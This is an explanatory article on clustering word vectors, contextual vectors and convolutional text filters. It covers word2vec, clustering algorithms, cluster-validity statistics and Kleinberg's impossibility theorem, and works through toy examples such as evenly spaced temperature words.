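# Clustering word vectors and convolutional filters to find readable groups in neural text models

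## Word vectors, text filters and what is being grouped

Neural text models compute with numbers, so they first replace each word with a vector, which is a list of numbers. Training sets these numbers, and no position in the list has a label. Clustering is one way to find out what information the vectors carry. An algorithm sorts a large collection of vectors into groups of similar ones, and people read the words or phrases in each group. If one group contains *Monday*, *Tuesday* and *Friday*, a reader may conclude that the model has learned a category of weekdays. That may be right, but the conclusion combines several claims and depends on which vectors were clustered.

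### How a word becomes a vector

A word vector is the fixed list of numbers that a model stores for a word (many papers call it a static word embedding). The best-known program for producing word vectors is word2vec, by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) proposed two alternative training tasks. The first predicts a word from the average of the vectors of the words around it, and worked best with four words on each side. The second, skip-gram, predicts the surrounding words from the middle one. People keep the table of vectors learned in training, since the predictions themselves are of little interest.

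Skip-gram holds two vectors for each word: $\vec{w}$ for its appearances in the middle, and $\vec{c}$ for its appearances as a neighbour, or "context". Predicting a neighbour out of a whole vocabulary is expensive, so Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, swapped that task for a yes-or-no question: does this pair of word and context come from the text, or from a random draw? The model's probability for "from the text" is

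$$\sigma(\vec{w}\cdot\vec{c}), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where the inner product $\vec{w}\cdot\vec{c}$ multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. For every real pair, training also draws $k$ random contexts $\vec{c}_1,\dots,\vec{c}_k$ and maximises

$$\log\sigma(\vec{w}\cdot\vec{c})+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-\vec{w}\cdot\vec{c}_i).$$

This raises the inner product for pairs that occur in the text and lowers it for random pairs. Goldberg and Levy (2014) point out in *word2vec Explained* that without the random pairs, training could make every vector identical and very long, since an inner product of about 40 already gives a probability of practically 1.

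The words *sofa* and *couch* both occur near *leather*, *cushions* and *sat*. Training pulls both words' vectors towards the context vectors of those neighbours, so the two vectors end up close together even if the words never share a sentence. This is useful because of what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, the premise that words in similar contexts have similar meanings.

The pulling story is plausible, but it isn't a proof. Goldberg and Levy call it "very hand-wavy", and on why the method gives good vectors they write "We don't really know." The same two researchers then got further. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that if the vectors are long enough lists, the training objective reaches its maximum when

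$$\vec{w}\cdot\vec{c}=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}-\log k.$$

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the word and the context, which measures how much more often they occur together than two unrelated words of the same frequencies would. In the ideal case, where the vectors match every PMI value exactly, two words that have the same PMI with every context also have the same inner product with every context vector. If the context vectors span the space, the two word vectors must then be identical. Real vectors have a few hundred numbers for vocabularies of perhaps 190,000 words, which is too few for an exact match, and Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that actual training brings similar words together.

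More recent theory uses text counts to predict how whole sets of word vectors are arranged. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, treat trained word vectors as the leading components of a table of PMI-like scores (the directions along which the table varies most). They observe that how often two month names occur together depends almost entirely on how far apart the months are in the year. They derive from this that the twelve month vectors should lie on a closed loop in calendar order. Vectors trained on Wikipedia do form such a loop, and so do the internal vectors of large language models.

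### Measuring how close two vectors are

A clustering algorithm needs a number for how similar two vectors are. Two measures dominate:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},\qquad d(a,b)=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}.$$

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points.

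Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can disagree about which vector is nearest. Let $a=(1,2)$, $b=(2,4)$ and $c=(2,1)$. The cosine of $a$ and $b$ is 1, because $b$ is $a$ doubled, and the cosine of $a$ and $c$ is 0.8, so $b$ is nearer to $a$ by cosine. But the Euclidean distance from $a$ to $b$ is 2.24 and from $a$ to $c$ is 1.41, so $c$ is nearer by Euclidean distance. If every vector is first scaled to length 1, both measures give the same ranking, because then $d^2=2-2\cos$.

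Words with close vectors appear in similar contexts, but they don't always have similar meanings. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) lists the nearest words by cosine in a set of word2vec vectors, and the nearest word to *bad* is *good*. The training task should produce this result, since the two adjectives fit into the same sentences, but it is unhelpful for sorting reviews into favourable and hostile. When Kim let the vectors change during training on movie reviews, the four nearest neighbours of *bad* became *terrible*, *horrible*, *lousy* and *stupid*.

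### One vector per word or one per occurrence

A word vector is the same wherever the word appears, so *bank* has one list of numbers for both rivers and money. A contextual vector is a list of numbers that a model computes for one occurrence of a word. Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, compute these vectors in a stack of layers, and each layer updates the vector at each position with information from other positions. A word therefore has one contextual vector per layer for each occurrence.

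Contextual vectors provide far more items to group than word vectors do. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) studied the names of the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. They collected 49,678 short excerpts of web text, each ending in the name of a day, and recorded the model's vector at that final word, whereas a table of word vectors would have provided only seven vectors. Word vectors can show only whether *Monday* lies near *Tuesday*, but one can also use contextual vectors to check whether all the Mondays stay together and whether anything lies between them and the Tuesdays.

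### A text network with one layer of filters

Word vectors are also the input to larger models, and one of the simplest is the convolutional network that Kim described. It classifies a sentence, for example as a favourable or a hostile review. The central part is the filter, a learned set of weights that slides over the text and gives a score to each run of $\ell$ consecutive words. Such a run is an n-gram. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, write the computation in four lines:

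$$u_i=[w_i;\dots;w_{i+\ell-1}]$$
$$F_{ij}=\langle u_i,f_j\rangle$$
$$p_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\max_i F_{ij}\right)$$
$$o=\mathrm{softmax}(Wp)$$

The first line joins the vectors of $\ell$ neighbouring words (an n-gram) end to end into one long vector $u_i$. The second line scores that n-gram by taking the inner product of $u_i$ and filter $f_j$, a list of weights of the same length. The third line keeps only the filter's highest score anywhere in the text, and ReLU replaces that score with zero if it is negative. The last line is a linear classifier that takes a weighted sum of the filters' results for each class and uses softmax to turn the sums into probabilities.

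(Kim adds a constant to each filter's scores and applies the ReLU before taking the maximum. With a ReLU the order makes no difference to the result, and a constant that is the same for every n-gram can't change which n-gram wins.)

In a made-up example, each word is represented by two numbers. *Very* is $(1,0)$, *good* is $(1,2)$, *film* is $(0,-1)$ and *not* is $(-3,0)$. One filter covers two words, with weights $(1,0)$ for the first and $(0.5,1)$ for the second.

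For the text "very good film", the joined vector of "very good" is $(1,0,1,2)$, and its score is $1+0+0.5+2=3.5$. The score of "good film" is $1+0+0-1=0$. The maximum is 3.5, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. If the classifier weights this filter by $+0.4$ for "favourable" and $-0.4$ for "hostile", the sums are 1.4 and −1.4, and softmax gives "favourable" a probability of about 0.94.

For "not good film", the score of "not good" is $-3+2.5=-0.5$, so "good film" has the highest score, 0. The filter then contributes nothing, and with no other filters the probability is 0.5. The classifier receives only that score, not the n-gram that produced it, so finding out what a filter responds to means going back to the texts and collecting the n-grams that scored high. Each score is a sum over words. In "very good", *very* contributes 1 and *good* 2.5, and Jacovi and colleagues use this split to sort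 a filter's n-grams into groups.

Kim's model had word vectors of 300 numbers and 100 filters at each of three widths (three, four and five words). On a standard set of movie reviews, it scored 76.1% when its word vectors started out random and were trained only on the reviews, 81.0% with ready-made word2vec vectors that stayed fixed, and 81.5% when training could also adjust those vectors. In a movie-review model, Jacovi and colleagues found that they could discard 99.99% of one filter's activations (the scores it outputs) without hurting the model's performance.

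Transformers have since replaced convolutional networks as the leading text models. Kim's entire filter layer has 360,000 weights, while Llama-3.1-8B has eight billion parameters. The networks that Jacovi and colleagues analyzed were smaller than Kim's and used 50 numbers per word. Most studies of text filters are therefore historical evidence about small models. They are still worth reading because, in a network this small, researchers can trace a group of phrases from the input to the decision.

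### What goes into the clustering algorithm

Researchers have clustered four kinds of object in these models:

- Word vectors, one per word in the vocabulary. A group is a set of words.
- Contextual vectors, one per occurrence. A group is a set of occurrences, perhaps all of the same word, perhaps of many words in similar roles.
- The n-grams that excite one filter. A group is a set of phrases, and several groups inside one filter suggest that it responds to several kinds of phrase.
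- Filters, or other units of a network, which one can compare by their weights or by their activations over many texts. A group is a set of units that do similar things.

Clusters of word vectors and clusters of filters are evidence about different things. In Kim's network with fixed vectors, the word vectors came from 100 billion words of Google News, and training the classifier on reviews did not change them. Clusters of those vectors may be sensible, but they can't show what the classifier learned from reviews. Evidence of that has to come from the filters, or from word vectors that were allowed to change during training.

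### Four claims about a cluster

A cluster is whatever set of items the algorithm has put together. Algorithms return clusters for almost any input, so the existence of one is not yet a finding. People who present a cluster as evidence may be making any of four claims about it:

- It is *readable* if people can name what its members share.
- It is *separated* if sparse space divides it from its neighbours.
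- It is *learned* if it exists because of training, and is absent from a suitable null model (a comparison case without the structure in question, such as an untrained network or a random grouping).
- It is *used* if removing or altering it changes the model's output more than a matched control does.

The month names show how little follows from the first claim. Suppose an algorithm set to make four groups divides the loop of months into four runs of three, one of which is June, July and August. A reader in the northern hemisphere would recognize that group as summer.

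It is not separated, though. If co-occurrence depends only on the interval between months, every month is equally far from the next one, so August is as close to September as it is to July. The algorithm could have cut one month later and returned July, August and September, which people would read just as happily as the third quarter. (Real counts follow the symmetry only approximately, so the actual spacing may be a little uneven.)

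The summer label also doesn't show that the group was learned. If the twelve months are split at random into four groups of three, about one split in five will contain a group of three consecutive months. Readers can also find themes in other groups, such as January, June and July. The full loop is much stronger evidence, because twelve points placed at random around a circle would fall into calendar order about once in 20 million tries. Training demonstrably produced the order of the months, but the boundary around summer came from the instruction to make four groups.

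*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use circular representations of months and weekdays to do calendar arithmetic, such as working out which month comes five months after November. This is evidence that the models use positions on the circle. It doesn't show that either model has a category for summer, because the arithmetic doesn't require one.

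Gupta and colleagues found that the contextual vectors of the seven weekday names form seven distinct clusters around a circle, with empty arcs between them in natural text. The 2024 experiments had suggested that the circle also represents continuous time, so that late Monday would lie part of the way to Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues did measure such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. An irrelevant phrase like "very rainy" moved the vectors about as much as the time of day did.

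They then tested directly whether the model uses the circle. They gave it openings such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the vector for *Wednesday* along the circle towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour hardly changed. They also took the difference between late and early hours and kept only the part that lies off the circle. A push of the same size in that direction shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore encodes the time of day at that word, but almost entirely outside the circle on which the seven clusters lie.

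## How clustering algorithms form groups, with or without gaps in the data

The summer months formed a group because the algorithm was told to make four groups, and most clustering algorithms need an instruction like this. Each algorithm then places the boundaries according to its own rule for a good group. To compare these rules, suppose a model stored a single number for each of six words: *cold* at 0, *cool* at 1, *mild* at 2, *warm* at 3, *hot* at 4 and *scorching* at 5. Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, but with one number per word, the calculations can be done by hand. The words are evenly spaced, so no gap separates them into groups. A gapped version moves *warm*, *hot* and *scorching* to 10, 11 and 12, which leaves a gap of 8 after *mild*.

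### K-means

K-means divides the data into K groups, and the researcher chooses K in advance. Each group has a centre. The objective is to place the centres so that the squared distances from all points to their nearest centres have the smallest possible total:

$$\mathrm{SSE}=\sum_{x}\min_{c}\lVert x-c\rVert^2$$

This total is the within-cluster sum of squares. Finding the best possible centres is computationally hard in general, so programs use a shortcut, described in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (Schubert, 2022). The program assigns every point to its nearest centre, then moves every centre to the average of its points, and repeats until no point changes group. Neither step can increase the sum of squares, and the number of possible groupings is finite, so the procedure always stops.

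With K=2 and starting centres at *cold* and *scorching*, the three lower words go to the first centre and the three higher words to the second. The centres move to 1 and 4, and then nothing changes. The sum of squares is 4, against 17.5 for all six words in one group. With K=3, the best result is the pairs *cold* and *cool*, *mild* and *warm*, *hot* and *scorching*, with a sum of squares of 1.5. Both results are easy to name (a cold half and a hot half, or chilly, temperate and hot), although the data have no gaps. In the gapped version, k-means with K=2 gives the same two halves with the same sum of squares. The objective depends only on how tight the groups are, so neither the groups nor the final score shows whether there is a gap between them.

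The result can also depend on the starting centres. If they are *cold* and *cool*, the first step leaves *cold* in a group by itself and puts the other five words together, with their average at 3. *Cool* is then nearer to *cold* and joins its group, which moves the centres to 0.5 and 3.5. *Mild* is now exactly 1.5 from both centres. In the version that Schubert describes, a tied point stays in its current group, so the procedure stops with *cold* and *cool* in one group, the other four words in the other, and a sum of squares of 5.5. Programs usually try several sets of starting centres and keep the result with the lowest sum of squares.

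The boundary between two k-means groups always lies halfway between their centres, and the objective treats all directions alike. Schubert explains that k-means therefore in effect assumes round clusters of the same size. It does badly when clusters have very different diameters, curve around each other, or stretch along some directions more than others. His text example uses five groups of newsgroup posts, which a common procedure had converted to weighted word counts and then reduced to two dimensions. The resulting points formed a cone, and the procedure had destroyed all the signal that a clustering algorithm could have used.

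The method is popular partly because it is fast. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of points, while the running time of the standard algorithm for building a tree of clusters grows with the cube of that number. For a vocabulary of 190,000 words, that difference can determine which method is practical.

### Merging upwards: Ward's criterion and single linkage

Agglomerative clustering starts with every item in its own group. It repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest distance between them until only one is left. The merges form a tree, in which the height of each join is the distance between the two groups it merged. To get a set of groups, the researcher cuts the tree at some height and keeps only the joins below the cut.

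Ward's criterion, which Joe Ward proposed in 1963, sets the cost of merging groups $A$ and $B$ to the resulting increase in the within-cluster sum of squares:

$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert\bar{a}-\bar{b}\rVert^2$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of items in $A$ and $\bar{a}$ is their average. Ward's criterion applies the k-means objective one merge at a time, so it also favours compact, roundish groups. The factor in front is larger for two large groups than for two small ones, so at the same distance the small ones merge first, which tends to keep group sizes similar.

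For the temperature words, merging any two neighbours adds 0.5 to the squared error, so five merges tie. If the program resolves ties from left to right, it forms the same three pairs as k-means. Joining two neighbouring pairs then adds 4, and the last merge adds 12. A cut between 4 and 12 gives two groups: *cold*, *cool*, *mild* and *warm* in one, and *hot* and *scorching* in the other. But if the program had first merged *cool* with *mild* and then *warm* with *hot*, *cold* and *scorching* would each have joined the nearer pair, adding 1.5 each time, and the tree would have split into two groups of three. Because later merges can't undo earlier ones, the way the program breaks ties determines whether *warm* is grouped with *cold* or with *hot*.

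Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, prove that any method that always produces a tree with exactly two branches at each fork will, for some data, produce a tree that depends on how the items are labelled. No way of scoring possible merges can therefore remove this dependence. Their remedy is to merge all tied groups at once.

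Single linkage instead defines the distance between two groups as the distance between their closest members. It can follow long, thin or curved clusters, because each point needs only one near neighbour in its group. All neighbouring temperature words are 1 apart, so every merge happens at height 1. A cut below 1 leaves six groups and a cut above 1 leaves one, with no preferred split in between.

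One way to choose where to cut the tree is by the lifetime of K clusters, which *An Overview on Clustering Methods* (2012) defines as the range of cut heights that produces K groups. With single linkage, the lifetimes of two, three, four and five groups are all zero for the evenly spaced words, while in the gapped version two groups last from height 1 to height 8. With Ward linkage, a long lifetime can look like strong evidence for two clusters even when the words are evenly spaced. The Ward tree built from left to right on those words has two groups at every height from 4 to 12, because the last merge joins large groups and Ward's formula gives such merges greater heights.

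### Mean shift

Mean shift does not need a number of groups. It places a bell curve of width $h$, the bandwidth, on every data point and adds the curves up, which gives an estimate of how dense the data are at each location. Every point then climbs to a peak of this density. Points that arrive at the same peak form a group. With bell curves, each step of the climb replaces the current position $x$ with a weighted average of the data in which nearby points count most:

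$$x\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\sum_i x_i\,e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2h^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2h^2}}$$

A group can have almost any shape because it consists of all the points on the slopes of one hill. The bandwidth indirectly sets the number of groups. For the evenly spaced words, a bandwidth of 0.4 gives six peaks, and so six groups. At 0.6 there are four groups, with *cold* and *cool* together, *hot* and *scorching* together, and the two middle words each alone. At 0.7 there are two groups, the same halves as before. At 1, all six words form a single group.

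An algorithm that follows density can split data even where there is no real gap. At a bandwidth of 0.7, the density has two peaks, just above 2 and just below 3, and the valley between them is only about 0.02% lower than the peaks. In the gapped version, with a bandwidth of 1, the density between the halves falls by more than 99.9%. The list of groups is identical in the two cases, so anyone claiming that the groups are separate also needs to report the depth of the valley, and ideally a range of bandwidths over which the split survives.

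### Choosing the number of groups

The sum of squares can't choose K by itself, because an extra centre always lowers it until every point sits on its own centre. Most of the standard remedies correct for this in some way. For the evenly spaced words, three common scores come out as follows (several groupings tie for the lowest sum of squares at K=4, and the table shows one of them):

| K | Grouping | Sum of squares | Variance ratio | Average silhouette |
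|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all six words | 17.5 | – | – |
| 2 | cold, cool, mild / warm, hot, scorching | 4 | 13.5 | 0.51 |
| 3 | cold, cool / mild, warm / hot, scorching | 1.5 | 16 | 0.42 |
| 4 | cold, cool / mild / warm / hot, scorching | 1 | 11 | 0.17 |

The elbow rule is to plot the sum of squares against K and choose the point where the curve bends and further groups bring little improvement. Here the bend is at K=2, where the sum of squares has dropped by 77%. This is weak evidence of clusters, because evenly spread data would produce nearly the same drop. Cutting an evenly filled line into K equal slices divides the sum of squares by K², so K=2 removes 75% of it.

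Schubert drew elbow plots for several artificial data sets, including three well-separated clusters, points scattered uniformly at random, and a single bell-shaped cloud. The curves all looked similar. He also tried various formulas that locate the elbow automatically, and none of them showed that the uniform data had no clusters. The two axes also measure unrelated things, and stretching one of them or including larger values of K can move the apparent bend.

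One of the alternatives that Schubert recommends is the variance ratio criterion, which Calinski and Harabasz published in the 1970s:

$$\mathrm{VRC}=\frac{(\mathrm{SSE}_1-\mathrm{SSE}_K)/(K-1)}{\mathrm{SSE}_K/(n-K)}$$

The variance ratio criterion compares the spread between groups with the spread inside them and adjusts for the number of groups. Higher values are better. For the six words it is highest at K=3, which differs from the K at the elbow. Schubert found that the criterion worked much better than the elbow formulas on data with real clusters, but that choosing the K with the highest value still divides uniform data into groups.

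The silhouette measures how well each point fits its own group. Let $a$ be a point's average distance to the other members of its group, and let $b$ be its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

The score is near 1 for a point in a tight group far from the others, 0 for a point as close to another group as to its own, and negative for a point closer to another group than to its own. A point alone in its group gets 0 by convention.

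When the words are split into two halves, *cold* is an average distance of 1.5 from the other words in its half and 4 from the words in the hot half, so its score is 2.5/4, or 0.625. *Cool* scores 0.667. *Mild*, at the boundary, has $a=1.5$ and $b=2$ and scores 0.25. The hot half has the same three scores, so the average is 0.51. When the words are split into three pairs, the two outer words score 0.6 and the four inner ones 0.33, which averages to 0.42. Choosing K by silhouette gives two groups because their average is higher.

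Leonard Kaufman and Peter Rousseeuw proposed a widely used rule of thumb for the average silhouette. Values above 0.70 indicate strong structure, values from 0.51 to 0.70 indicate "reasonable structure", and values from 0.26 to 0.50 indicate weak structure that could be artificial. Six evenly spaced words just qualify as reasonably structured. Filling the line with more evenly spaced words raises the silhouette of the two halves towards 0.63, well inside the "reasonable" band. The gapped version scores 0.87, so the silhouette does respond to a gap, but a middling value doesn't prove that there is one.

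The silhouette also cannot indicate a single group, because $b$ is defined only when there is a second group. It was highest at four clusters on Schubert's uniform data and at three on his single bell-shaped cloud. Beyond such toy data, researchers who clustered contextual vectors from the language model BERT found both the elbow and the silhouette unreliable.

The gap statistic deals with the missing baseline directly. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed running the same clustering algorithm on artificial data without clusters and comparing the sums of squares:

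$$\mathrm{Gap}(K)=E\left[\log \mathrm{SSE}'_K\right]-\log \mathrm{SSE}_K$$

$\mathrm{SSE}'_K$ is computed from artificial data, and $E$ is the average over many random sets of that data. The method selects the smallest K for which $\mathrm{Gap}(K)$ is at least $\mathrm{Gap}(K+1)$ minus an allowance for random variation between the artificial sets. Since K=1 is among the candidates, the method can return a result of no clusters.

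The null model here is a uniform random scatter. Six random points between 0 and 5 have, on average, a sum of squares of about 10.4 around their common centre. The temperature words are more spread out, with a sum of squares of 17.5, so their gap at K=1 is negative.

The scatter has to fill some region, and R Documentation's *index.Gap* page describes two ways to choose it. A program can draw each coordinate separately over its observed range, or it can first rotate the data to their main axes and draw along those. When the coordinates of word vectors are correlated, the unrotated box has large corners with no words in them, so real data may look clustered merely because they are narrower than the box.

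The gap statistic's results also depend somewhat on other details, such as whether it uses a logarithm. According to *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (2011), every K that passes the original test also passes without the logarithm, but some K pass only without it, so that version can stop at fewer groups. Tibshirani and colleagues found in their own simulations that the gap statistic usually beat its competitors. But Schubert found that it failed to recognize his uniform data as unclustered, even though uniform data are its null model. On his harder data sets, its estimate changed from one random run to the next.

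### Testing whether the data cluster at all

One can also ask whether there are any clusters before running a clustering algorithm. The Hopkins statistic compares two kinds of distance, as *Clustering of Musical Pieces through Complex Networks* (2017) sets out. For a sample of real items, $r$ is the distance from an item to its nearest real neighbour. For an equal number of random points in the same region, $a$ is the distance from a random point to the nearest real item. Then

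$$H=\frac{\sum a}{\sum r+\sum a}.$$

Under the null hypothesis, the real items are scattered uniformly at random, so the two sums are similar and $H$ is about 0.5. If the items form tight clusters, their neighbours are close while most random points land in empty space, so $H$ approaches 1. Perfectly regular spacing moves $H$ towards 0. For the temperature words, each $r$ is 1 and the average $a$ is 0.25, which gives $H=0.2$, so the words are spaced more regularly than a random scatter. *Feature Space Topology Control via Hopkins Loss* (2025) treats values above 0.75 as a tendency to cluster, at a 90% confidence level.

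Comparing published values can mislead for two reasons. First, some researchers reverse the scale. In *Group Communication Analysis* (2018), for instance, clustered data have values near 0. The temperature words would get 0.8 on that scale, which a reader used to the other scale would take for clear evidence of clusters. Second, the value depends on the region from which the random points come, which *Mining the Workload of Real Grid Computing Systems* (2014) mentions as the sampling window problem. Drawing them from −5 to 10 instead of 0 to 5 raises the average $a$ for the same six words to 1.75 and $H$ to 0.64.

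Even a correct rejection of randomness proves less than it seems to, because a single dense cloud with thin edges isn't a uniform scatter either. Hartigan and Hartigan's dip test has a more suitable null hypothesis, namely that the data have one peak. *Deep Clustering Evaluation* (2024) gives its definition:

$$D(F)=\inf_{G}\,\sup_{z}\,\lvert F(z)-G(z)\rvert$$

$F(z)$ is the share of the data at or below $z$, and $G$ ranges over all distributions with a single peak. The dip is the largest vertical distance between $F$ and the closest $G$. The test judges whether a dip is large by comparing it with dips from uniform random data, because the uniform distribution is the single-peaked distribution that is hardest to tell from one with several peaks. For the six words the dip is 1/12, the smallest value possible for six points, so the test gives no reason to suspect clusters.

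The dip test works on single numbers, while word vectors are long lists of numbers. *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (2016) therefore applies the test to the distances between all pairs of points. The evenly spaced words have five pairs at distance 1, four at 2, three at 3, two at 4 and one at 5, so the counts fall steadily. In the gapped version, the distances form two separate groups, one at 1 and 2 and the other from 8 to 12. In the simulations, the dip test classified single-cluster data as unclusterable every time, and it detected multiple clusters in at least 97.9% of cases for almost all the clustered data sets. It was not sensitive to outliers, however, while Silverman's test treated them as small clusters. The right choice between the two tests depends on whether a few odd words should count as a group.

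### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Every method so far has depended on something besides the data, whether K, a cut height, a bandwidth or a null model. In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, gave a mathematical account of why such choices are hard to avoid. He considered any function that takes the distances between items and returns one grouping, and asked for three properties:

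- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number leaves the grouping unchanged.
- Richness: for every possible grouping, some set of distances leads to it.
- Consistency: shrinking distances within the groups and stretching distances between them leaves the grouping unchanged.

Each sounds harmless. Kleinberg proved that no function has all three.

*On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) points out that for two items, Scale Invariance and Richness conflict even without Consistency. Two items have only one distance between them, and rescaling can turn it into any other distance. Scale Invariance therefore requires the function to always give the same answer, but Richness requires it to join the items at some distances and separate them at others.

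With more items, the proof compares two groupings, one of which subdivides the other. For the six temperature words, these can be the single group of all six and its division into halves. The words' positions on the line no longer matter, since the function must handle any distances. By Richness, some set of distances leads to the single group, and by Consistency, the function must still return that group if all those distances shrink. So there is some threshold, say 1, such that the function returns one group if no distance exceeds it. By similar reasoning, there are two thresholds for the halves, say 2 and 10, such that the function returns the halves if all distances within a half are at most 2 and all distances between the halves are at least 10.

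If every distance within a half is 0.1 and every distance between the halves is 1, no distance exceeds 1, so the function must return one group. Multiplying every distance by 10 raises the distances within a half to 1 and those between the halves to 10, so the function must return the halves. But scale invariance requires the grouping to stay the same. Other thresholds lead to the same contradiction, because one can always make the distances within the halves small enough.

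Kleinberg used single linkage with three stopping rules to show that any two of the properties are compatible. Stopping at a fixed number of groups violates Richness, stopping at a fixed distance violates Scale Invariance, and stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates Consistency. The two distance rules put the evenly spaced words into either six groups or one. Stopping at two groups, with ties broken in list order, puts the first five words together and leaves *scorching* alone.

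K-means fails Consistency even with K fixed. Kleinberg's counterexample has a large, loose group and a small group slightly further away. Pulling the large group's points into two tight clumps shrinks only distances within that group, so Consistency requires the grouping to stay the same. But the sum of squares is now lowest with one centre in each clump, so K-means puts the small group in the same cluster as one of the clumps.

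That example can equally count against Consistency. *Clustering Redemption* objects that a good method should arguably change its answer if a cluster has visibly split in two. Kleinberg considered a weaker version of Consistency, which lets groups split further under such changes. The impossibility remains, but some functions satisfy both this weaker version and scale invariance, and can return every grouping except the one in which each item is alone.

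Another solution is to return a whole tree instead of one grouping, since a tree can contain both the original cluster and its new parts. Kuroda and colleagues restated the three properties for trees, added a requirement that labels not matter, and proved that infinitely many methods satisfy them all. Single linkage is one of them if it merges tied groups together, but Ward's method isn't. The methods can differ greatly, but any finite set of them agrees on clusters whose largest internal distance is small enough compared with the distance to the nearest outsider. That ratio is 2 for the halves of the evenly spaced words and 0.25 in the gapped version. So when the gap around a group is wide enough, the choice among these methods doesn't affect the group, although the required width depends on which methods are compared. A researcher who wants one set of groups must still decide where to cut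 the tree.

In *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), Margareta Ackerman and Ben-David gave a different reply, arguing that the impossibility comes largely from Kleinberg's choice to define a clustering function. His Consistency property requires that a good grouping stays good when its groups become tighter and further apart, and also that no other grouping becomes better than it. Their example starts with a good division into six clusters. After a change that Consistency covers, a division into three fits the data better, although the original six are no worse than before.

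Ackerman and Ben-David therefore applied the properties to a measure that scores a given grouping. Scale invariance now means that rescaling the distances leaves the score unchanged. Richness means that every grouping, except the trivial ones that put all items in one group or each item in its own, has the best score for some set of distances between items. Consistency means that tightening the groups and moving them apart never makes the score worse. They proved that these requirements don't conflict by presenting one measure that meets all three.

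Their measure, Relative Margin, picks one item from each group as its centre. For every other item, it divides the distance to the nearest centre by the distance to the second nearest. The score is the average of these ratios for the centres that make it lowest, and a lower score means a better grouping. When the evenly spaced words are split into halves, the best centres are *cool* and *hot*, and the ratios 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 average to 0.375. Splitting the words into three pairs scores 0.5, so the halves are the better grouping by this measure.

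Another of their measures, Weakest Link, also satisfies the requirements. It divides the largest step needed to travel between members of the same group by the shortest distance between groups. For the evenly spaced words, the halves and the pairs both score 1, so neither grouping is better. In the gapped version, the halves score 1/8. Groups that gather around a centre score well on Relative Margin, while groups with empty space between them score well on Weakest Link. Both measures satisfy the axioms, so a researcher who wants to claim a gap still has to choose a measure that is sensitive to gaps.

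## Groups among the vectors of single words

The six temperature words had made-up positions. In a real vocabulary, the distances come from text, so the groups depend on which features of the text the researcher counted or trained on. People were grouping words this way two decades before word2vec.

### Word classes from counts

At IBM, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language*, tackled a practical problem in predicting the next word of a text. Their training text had about 366 million words and a vocabulary of 260,741, but only 14.5 million of the 68 billion possible word pairs ever occurred in it. If *Thursday* behaves much like *Friday*, counts for one can stand in for missing counts of the other. They therefore put each word $w$ into one class $c$ and predicted in two steps, first the class of the next word and then the word itself:

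$$P(w_2\mid w_1)=P(c_2\mid c_1)\,P(w_2\mid c_2)$$

The best classes are those that give the training text the highest probability. For a long text, these turn out to be the classes with the greatest average mutual information between neighbours:

$$I=\sum_{c_1,c_2}P(c_1,c_2)\,\log\frac{P(c_1,c_2)}{P(c_1)\,P(c_2)}$$

This is the PMI of two classes, averaged over all pairs of neighbouring words in the text. It is high when the class of one word is a good predictor of the class of the next.

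Nobody knew a practical way to find the best classes, so Brown and colleagues used agglomerative clustering. Each step merges the two classes that lose the least mutual information when combined. Suppose a text consists of the phrases *Monday morning*, *Friday morning*, *red car* and *blue car*, all equally common, and only pairs inside a phrase count. The mutual information starts at 1 bit, because the first word determines which of two equally likely words comes second. Merging *Monday* with *Friday* loses nothing. Merging *Monday* with *red* loses half a bit, because in half of the phrases the class of the first word then gives no information about the second word. The algorithm therefore merges *Monday* with *Friday* rather than with *red*, although it has no information about meaning.

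The procedure was too slow for more than about 5,000 words. For the full vocabulary, they gave each of the 1,000 most frequent words its own class, then added the other words one at a time in order of frequency. After each addition, they merged the two classes whose merger caused the smallest loss.

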